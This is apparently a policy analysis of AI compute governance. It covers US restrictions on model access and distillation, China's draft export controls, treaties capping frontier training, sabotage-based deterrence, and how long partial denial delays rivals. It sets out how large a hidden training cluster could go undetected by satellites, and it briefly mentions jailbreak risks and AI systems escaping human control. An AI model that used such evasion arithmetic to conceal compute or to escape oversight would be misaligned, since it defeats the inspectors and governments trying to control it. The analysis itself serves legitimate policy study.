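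Just Security calls on the government to punish the Chinese companies directly, first with trade restrictions, then with limits on renting American computing power, and finally by cutting them off from the American financial system. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, which the United States cannot yet replace. The record of trade restrictions is discouraging. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, and Anthropic says Zhipu was distilling Claude 17 months later. The listing restricts purchases of American technology, but CNAS wrote on 2 June 2026 that the department did not consider answers from a model running on American servers something it could control.

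### The June 2026 order

Ten days later the department did that with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. The order shut out users abroad until Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and it also applied to foreigners inside the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. Some are now citizens or permanent residents, but the order could still have kept many engineers from using models they had helped to build.

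An executive order of 2 June had meanwhile set up a voluntary system for developers to let the government examine their best models for up to 30 days before release. The order said that it created no licensing requirement. But OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the system. Developers and their foreign customers therefore have little idea what might lead to another restriction.

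Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the June order, accept that a model with strong hacking skills could give a hostile government a real advantage if its safeguards failed. Limiting access also makes distillation harder. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5, which is not open to the general public.

Most arguments against such orders concern allies. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They argue that countries will increasingly need frontier models to defend their power grids and hospitals from hackers, although most successful attacks still exploit basic security failings. They recommend that allies negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models on their own hardware in case that access fails. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an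 American restriction meant to protect security could leave allies dependent on China.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think this has already begun. Z.ai released its open GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as having no export-control risk. Neither company could have built its model in response to the order, because training takes too long, and Chinese models were gaining users on OpenRouter long before June. But the advertisements suggest that both companies expected customers to worry about losing access to American models.

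The government could instead vet users by who they are and what they need a model for, regardless of nationality. Anthropic's September report says this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities, because its filters cannot tell whether an expert is designing a medicine or a toxin. A hospital in an allied country could pass such a check, but the June order would have barred it unless Anthropic obtained a licence.

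### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some models, AI agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to install a restricted model on machines abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The June order did nearly the opposite, restricting the use of models that never left Anthropic's control. China's approach would let it keep foreign customers and possibly cut them off later, while making it harder for them to get a copy.

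The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, Beijing can do more than Washington to slow their spread. Even simplified licensing would let Beijing refuse permission for a model it considered too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

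## Proposals to limit frontier training worldwide

Every AI control that governments have tried leaves some developers free to train frontier models. American chip rules do not restrict American companies, nor would China's draft export controls restrict Chinese ones. Some researchers want a limit that would also apply to the leading states. Most of them fear that a developer will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. If they are right, it hardly matters which country builds it first, and a limit that exempts the leading states is useless. No government has adopted such a limit.

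### Chips in exchange for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check that governments enforced them on their own developers. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that passed these checks.

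Belfield would build this in four steps. First, chipmakers and sellers would log every transfer in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. Second, the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it, and auditors would make random checks. Third, manufacturers would add security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location. Members would wait until the last step to cut off countries that stayed outside. Those countries would soon fall behind because chips become outdated quickly.

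He thinks chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

But this agreement would let any member that satisfied the agency train models as large as it liked. Belfield pairs the plan with a joint frontier project led by the United States, and he expects China to stay outside the agency, at least at first. The agreement would therefore let the leaders set conditions for everyone else.

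### A cap on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

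This is a very low limit. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running continuously at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take nine days to perform 10^22 operations and two and a half years to perform 10^24.

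Other plans are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures for where their bans would start, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 10^25 and proposes building part of it into the hardware. For example, a chip might stop working unless its owner renewed a licence, or might connect only to a fixed set of other chips. Engineers would still have to develop much of this technology.

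Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could already police the data centres they know about. Cameras and sensors would record activity, power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training job and check that they got the same result. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. New chips would be fairly easy to track because so few factories make them. The weak point is existing chips that nobody declares.

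### What a hidden cluster could do

Suppose a government hides 100,000 H100s and trains a model on them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip performs at most 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If the chips average 40 per cent of that speed, the total is

100,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 7 × 10^26 operations.

With 16-bit numbers, the total would be about half as much. Either total is well above 10^26 operations, which the largest training runs probably passed only in 2025. Will DePue's estimates for recent Chinese models go up to 3,000 Blackwell chips running for three months, which by the same calculation would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations. The secret run might still fall short of the best American runs. OpenAI does not publish the size of its runs, but it probably has about seventy times as many chips as this hypothetical cluster.

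Under a treaty, though, the leaders would have stopped, and a cheat would only have to exceed the limit. The hidden cluster would pass 10^24 operations in three and a half hours, and even 1,000 chips would do so in about two weeks.

Sales records are the best way to find out whether such a cluster could exist. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Chips smuggled into China would be enough for about six more, based on the central estimate, though the two figures may overlap. These are upper bounds, since ordinary owners probably hold many of the missing chips in small numbers. Intelligence agencies may also know where some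 of them are.

Finding the buildings is harder. Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment, but smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that. The table shows how the signs become fainter as data centres get smaller, again assuming 100 days of training at 40 per cent of peak speed.

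| Hidden H100s | Power | Operations in 100 days | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | 7 × 10^26 | A very large site, hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 7 × 10^25 | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 7 × 10^24 | Chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 7 × 10^23 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

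Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods would find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records would help to find hidden data centres, because a data centre draws much the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and a government could avoid the public grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate enough electricity for 100,000 H100 chips.

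In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest checking the records of companies that supply other specialised data-centre equipment and inspecting declared sites for hidden rooms. They warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small clusters, which would make each site harder to spot.

A training limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves a wide safety margin, but it cannot be enforced by satellite, because clusters too small to identify in satellite images could exceed it within weeks. Inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to enforce, but it would allow larger training runs than any developer is known to have completed by 2025.

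### Restricting research

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations required falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need 10,000 in just over two years and 1,000 in just over four. The required cluster, which satellites can find today, would become too small for them to find. The draft treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

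*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance or make cheating less likely. Compliance is hard to check because research can require very few chips. Scher cites a study that found developers needed fewer than eight H100e to work out about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty would let anyone own twice that many without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, and finding out which ones takes more chips.

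Researchers may be easier to track. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and regards whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the best ways to find secret projects. He suggests offering asylum to informants' families and paying rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010. At known developers, AI systems could read the code and report only whether it broke the rules. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in any training on monitored chips, to prevent a secret laboratory from using its discoveries there.

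Most people and investors would probably leave a field that had become illegal. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, so a secret project might soon need hardly any staff, only chips and a capable model. Few people would then be able to inform on it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had to hide the purpose of its germ weapons work from thousands of its own staff. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for any such ban.

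### Sabotage as enforcement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that governments would honour a moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They rely instead on the threat of sabotage. A great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival were close to dominating the world with AI or losing control of it, and knowing this should deter each side from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Terrorists and small hostile states are harder to deter, so the strategy depends on denying them the technology by tracking chips and guarding model weights.

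Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that starts with spying and covert interference, then moves to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They want rivals to agree on the steps beforehand, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want rivals to build large data centres away from cities. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

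An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that everyone would notice a nuclear attack, but a dangerous training run may look like any other, so governments would have to guess when to act. Bombing has had mixed results even against Iraq and Iran, which, unlike the United States and China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage also comes too late once a developer has finished a model and stored copies elsewhere.

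A hidden cluster is as hard to attack as to inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this, and argue that the fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to let rivals inspect their data centres. Using the threat to secure inspections seems better than carrying it out. Scher and colleagues would also let coalition members disrupt a forbidden project, but only after diplomacy and sanctions had failed.

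### The case against a global limit

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, argues that AI has nothing like enriched uranium for inspectors to look for. He writes in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that a data centre training a model looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather, and that a determined person needs only a credit card and a cloud account. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also see no physical bottleneck.

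This is true of small models, but nobody can rent 100,000 chips with a credit card, and the chip supply chain has very few companies. Koonin's point about what the chips are doing is stronger. Weapons-grade uranium is suspicious in itself, but an inspector who finds a large cluster still has to learn what it computes. Verifying the biological weapons treaty poses the same problem. Stationing inspectors inside data centres might solve it for AI, but governments would have to let them in.

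Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit whenever a model reached a set level of performance with less compute. These reductions could keep up with steady progress but not a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into withstanding misuse, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals secure their computers.

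The great powers' reluctance is a more immediate obstacle. Koonin expects states to comply when they have little to lose by it and to cheat otherwise, and AI could bring them both wealth and military power. He also thinks democracies would comply openly while authoritarian governments only pretended to. His first claim has some historical support. Lamberth and Scharre find in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

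*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent. One of them argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would have to give up its lead in AI. China might object to any treaty that locked in its shortage of chips.

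Scher and colleagues reply that governments would see their interests differently if they believed the danger was real. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction reason enough to stop. They also accept that a country stopping alone would achieve little, since a Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. Lamberth and Scharre's history is encouraging in one respect, because agreements are easier when few countries have to join, and here the United States and China matter far more than the rest.

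The United States and China are still a long way from a cap on frontier training. In September 2026 they agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). At the time, President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two governments can cooperate. Scher and colleagues also envisage starting with small transparency measures of this kind.

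Koonin's other political objection is that limits on AI would delay better medicines and higher crop yields, so doctors and farmers would join the opposition. A country without nuclear weapons loses little in daily life by comparison. The draft treaty would let existing models keep running and exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but people would still lose whatever benefits larger general models might have brought. Koonin prefers narrow agreements where the harm is severe and the benefits are few, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons or attack the systems that control nuclear weapons.

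A worldwide cap would also concentrate power. The United States and China would initially run the draft treaty's governing council, and Belfield concedes that his plan could draw the complaint long made against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it allows some countries what it forbids to others. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would be worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Only someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon would find this persuasive.

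The research ban would require the most surveillance. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detectors, sting operations and automatic scanning of what people ask AI models. He warns that governments could use such tools for political repression, and prefers automated checks in which a person gets involved only if something is found. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would keep these powers and extend them to later technologies. A cap that lasted only a year or two could probably do without most of these tools, but a longer cap would need them more each year as methods improved.

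### How an agreement could end

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI is safe to develop, possibly for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in making AI systems behave as intended, and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want a single, internationally monitored project to do the work.

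Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mainly cover how one member can leave. Conditions for ending an AI agreement would be hard to write. A panel of experts might weigh the risks differently from the governments it advised, and companies would try to pass any test without necessarily making their models safer. An expiry date is simpler, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race.

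Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would decide what developers must show before members raise the limit. After that, members would raise it in stages. Any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty suddenly started to catch up.

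A departing member could also do a great deal in four months, because the draft treaty leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's models. At the rate in the earlier example, a government with a million H100e could perform 10^27 operations in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of such a quick restart. If members instead dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI services they already have.

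## How much time partial denial buys, and what it is worth

A worldwide cap on training would have to come down every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. The same trend weakens export controls and most other forms of partial denial. A control keeps an actor from a capability only until it takes so little computing that the actor can build it anyway. The value of the delay therefore depends on how fast the computing requirement is falling and on what everyone else does in the meantime.

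### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training a program to classify photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to chips that perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms that need fewer operations to reach the same result. Language models also became cheaper to train. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, trained with more compute than GPT-3.

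Computation per dollar now doubles about every two and a half years, or grows roughly 1.3 times a year. Better algorithms matter more. The draft treaty's research ban rests on an estimate that they cut the operations needed to reach a given capability threefold a year. If that is right, the two together reduce the cost of training to that capability to about a quarter each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $250 million to match next year and about $1 million in five years.

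Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours that the current rate is much higher, with algorithms improving tenfold each year. He guesses that companies calculate such figures from how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. That calculation captures the full benefit of methods that work best in very large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one popular design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger. A newcomer trying to reproduce an old capability cheaply will use smaller runs and so benefit less. The price of a fixed capability is therefore probably falling by less than the rumours suggest, though only the companies have the data to check.

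### Who wants it at each price

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a study for RAND, uses a simple economic model to show how falling prices affect a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from people it doesn't trust. Each actor compares the capability's value to it with the cost of acquiring it. At a billion dollars, only a few governments and companies will find it worth having. As the price falls, the number of actors who want the capability increasingly exceeds the number the government will tolerate, and the government has to stop the rest from acquiring it. A control can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy or finds a way around it.

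A higher price changes the decision only for actors who would barely have chosen to buy at the lower one. A great power that expects an enormous military advantage will pay double, and a street gang could not have afforded the original price. The control deters actors in between, who become smaller and more numerous as the price falls.

Sytsma finds that a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Judging by the model's logic, these could be that the price keeps falling, that enough untrusted actors value the capability above its price, and that policing them costs more than governments will pay. Governments can do little about the first because the whole industry is working to cut costs. They can affect the second by raising the price or by giving actors less reason to want the capability, as the United States did when it protected allies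 that went without nuclear weapons.

For the third, Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Checking chips at the few factories that make them is one such method, because the number of factories stays the same however many customers there are. Vetting every customer of every cloud company does not qualify, because the work grows with each new customer.

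### What a higher price adds

The length of the delay follows from two numbers. Suppose a capability costs *C* today and its cost falls by a factor *g* each year, so that after *t* years it costs *C*/*g*^*t*. An actor with a budget *B* can afford it once that cost has come down to *B*, which takes ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *g* years. If a control multiplies the cost by *k*, then *C* becomes *kC*, and the wait grows by

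extra delay = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

The length of the delay does not depend on a company's budget. A rich company and a poor one reach the capability on different dates, but the control postpones both dates by the same amount.

| The control multiplies the cost by | Cost falls 3 times a year | Cost falls 4 times a year | Cost falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 months | 3.5 months | 2.1 months |
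| 2 | 7.6 months | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2 years |

Smuggled chips cost Chinese buyers one and a half to two times the normal price. If chips were a developer's only expense and it could buy as many as it liked, this markup would delay it by two to eight months. Raising the price tenfold instead of twofold is much harder for the government and adds perhaps another year. The delay also comes only once, so a control that doubles the price this year does not add another six months next year unless the government tightens it again.

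All this applies to actors who train their own models. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads an open-weight model of similar ability, pays almost none of the training cost. Open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones, so a small group will usually get a capability that way long before it could afford to train a model that has it.

### A tenfold gap and a lag of months

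A rival state's spending does not stand still while prices fall, so the calculation for China needs one more growth rate. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American developer's compute. Both quadruple their compute each year, roughly the recent pace of the leading American companies, and both improve their algorithms threefold. The effective compute of each, meaning its operations adjusted for how well its methods use them, then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 a year. The Chinese developer reaches the American's present position once its own effective compute has grown tenfold:

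ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

If both only doubled their compute each year, the answer would be 15 months.

Chinese models are closer than that. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was about five months behind in early August 2026, much like Kimi K3 before it, and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro was about six months behind later that month. At the same growth rate, a five-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 3 to 1 in effective compute.

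Part of the difference comes from comparing total compute with single models. A developer that is short of chips can put a larger share of them into one training run, while the leader uses most of its chips to serve customers and run experiments. Efficient methods, imitation and distillation explain some of the rest, as do American models that only their developers can test so far. The growth rates are also rough estimates. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the expected lag would be seven and a half months, and much of the difference would disappear.

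By the same calculation, if the November 2026 rule on rented chips moved the ratio from 10:1 to 15:1, the lag would grow by about two months. A control that slows the growth of the rival's compute does more in the long run. If Chinese developers' compute grew threefold a year while American developers' grew fourfold, the lag would lengthen by about 1.4 months every year for as long as the difference lasted. This favours limits on chipmaking equipment, which restrict how fast China can add chips, over measures that only make each chip more expensive.

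### Better methods also help the leader

Pilz and colleagues explain why falling costs need not close the gap between leaders and followers. When chips or algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Small developers gain from the access effect, but all developers, including the leaders, gain from the performance effect.

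In their example, a large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. A company with a moderate budget does so later, and eventually an individual can too. By then, the large investor has much more capable models. The leaders' advantage can even grow, because they have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best methods to themselves.

A developer's lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy, so further spending gained the leaders almost nothing and others caught up. Some harmful uses may have a similar ceiling. A criminal who wants to break into a poorly defended hospital network gains little from a model better than the task requires. But in direct contests, such as financial trading, even a small advantage can be worth a great deal.

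In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes two things a government can try to deny. One is the frontier, meaning whatever the largest developers are doing at the time, and the other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Toner thinks chip controls are realistic for the frontier, because a frontier cluster may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, but useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement. She compares denying a fixed capability to controlling a nuclear weapon that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch mines and enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

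Many disputes about denial confuse delaying a rival state with keeping AI from terrorists. A control that keeps China some months behind the frontier may do nothing to stop a terrorist group from using a two-year-old model, and the group's success would not show that the control had failed against China.

### What people can do with the delay

Toner calls the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, and can use this time to prepare. They could prepare for cyberattacks by helping power and water companies improve their security, and by building the newest models' abilities into defensive software before attackers have them. They could prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner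 offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by the stage at which they act. Some make an attack harder to attempt, for instance by limiting access to something the attacker needs, and some make it less likely to succeed. Others, such as spare equipment and plans for quick repairs, reduce the damage afterwards. This last group is useful even when nobody predicted the attack, and it works just as well if the attacker used no AI.

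Leading developers can help by using their best models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work better in some fields than others. In biotechnology, the attacker may have such an advantage that even a much better model cannot produce a cure in time.

A few months is enough for some of these tasks but not others. A software company can fix a serious flaw in weeks, but a hospital may need years to replace equipment that runs on obsolete software, and a government may need years to set up factories that can produce vaccines at short notice. Sytsma would use the time to focus on the specific inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models become common. The history of biological weapons supports this advice. Inspectors exposed Iraq's programme through its purchases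 of growth medium, and Aum Shinrikyo had money and a trained biologist but still failed at the practical work.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay wide release, which she supports in a limited form. They can also test for dangerous abilities earlier to get more warning. Earlier testing takes nothing away from honest users, and rivals have no reason to evade it.

Delay can also improve a government's position in negotiations. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in Noahpinion by writers from the Institute for Progress (IFP), recommends extending the American lead over China to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage. The proposals respond to a July 2026 letter in which, IFP reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

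Leverage is useful only to a government that is willing to trade its lead away. An article in War on the Rocks argues that two states might accept monitoring of each other's large training runs if neither expected a small lead to produce a lasting monopoly. If a large lead looked decisive, the state behind would welcome monitoring, but the leader would have no reason to take part. A bigger lead could therefore make Washington less willing to bargain, even though it would have more to offer. China may also prefer to wait if it expects to have plenty of its own chips in a few years.

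The remaining benefit is that fewer governments and companies have to agree. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that the barriers to entry in AI are high at the frontier but lower, and falling, for anyone reproducing what already exists. Today an agreement on frontier training would mainly need the United States and China. If negotiations took five years, dozens of developers might by then be able to train models as strong as today's best. Controls that slow this spread keep the negotiation manageable, although most of the countries they would keep out cannot currently afford frontier training anyway.

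### What the delay costs

Denied buyers look for substitutes, as China has done with Huawei's chips, and the formula gives an idea of how much this shortens the delay. Suppose a control makes training ten times more expensive for a rival while prices fall fourfold a year. The control then delays the rival by 20 months. If the rival's own industry later brings the cost down to twice the normal price, only six months of that delay remain. The denying state's companies will also have lost the customers.

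Denial also tends to make the rival harder to watch. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China to stop offering its most powerful models for public download. DePue worked out from published weights which chips Chinese developers had used, and anyone can test a published model without asking its developer. If the best Chinese models stay on Chinese servers, American officials will find it harder to know how large their lead is, and may overreact to rumours.

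Secrecy between companies has a similar effect inside the United States. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models and developers, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public and foreign governments with little basis for judging the danger themselves. A few weeks later, OpenAI's chief scientist made the opposite choice. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published measurements of how well the company's models predict text. He accepted that competitors would learn from them because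 he thought the industry urgently needed shared safety measures.

Denial also harms allies. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days of lost access under the June order. The damage to allies' trust could weaken denial itself, because the controls on chipmaking equipment depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments. If those governments came to see American controls as a threat to their own access, they would have less reason to keep refusing sales to China.

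Finally, a lead does nothing for safety if the leader uses it only to go faster. American developers are also racing one another, with short leads. By Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's best public model in late May 2026 was about 12 weeks behind OpenAI's. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and took first place by less than a point. If a single company stopped for five months because China was five months behind, an American competitor would soon overtake it. For the United States to use its lead to proceed more cautiously, the companies would have to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

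### If AI speeds up the research

These calculations all assume steady progress, but there are signs that progress has sped up. Until the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by six points a year. Since then, it has risen by 14 a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. More recently, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used measurements published by OpenAI to calculate that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

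AI systems doing more of the research is only one possible cause of the speedup. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two, but at different times. That would fit two companies adopting the same training method a year apart. Researchers estimate that AI raises their own productivity by about twofold to fourfold, but METR (2026) notes that the reports containing those figures advise a great deal of caution about them.

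If AI comes to drive the research, and algorithms improve thirtyfold a year instead of threefold while compute still grows fourfold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be less than six months behind instead of 11. The leader would still have ten times the effective compute, and each month would bring far more progress, so six months might be worth as much to a government seeking an advantage over a rival as 11 are now. But a hospital replacing its computers, or diplomats negotiating a treaty, would have about half as much time.

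This assumes that the follower's research speeds up just as much. It might not, because once AI models do the research, a developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many of them. If the leader's algorithms improved thirtyfold a year and the follower's only threefold, the gap in effective compute would grow from 10 to 1 to about 32 to 1 within six months. At its old pace, the follower would then need almost 17 months to reach where the leader stood. In that case, chip controls would matter much more than they do today.

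Whether the leader could keep up such a pace depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Davidson describes a common estimate, which divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If the result is above one, each improvement makes the next come sooner, and progress can accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. If it is below one, the acceleration fades and followers have time to catch up. Past growth in compute has inflated the estimates, since many methods work better at larger scale, but Davidson thinks the error is probably small. He wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle it.

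Copying would also have larger effects once models can do research, because a rival that distils or steals one gets help building the next. This is partly why CNAS thinks the United States should act against distillation as AI begins to accelerate its own development. The leader could protect its lead by keeping its strongest models for internal use, but defenders outside the company would then lose the early access that makes an adaptation buffer useful, and might not learn of a new capability until a second developer had it.

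Toner accepts that adaptation may not be enough if AI advances very fast. She would be pessimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also does not expect adaptation to help much against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.
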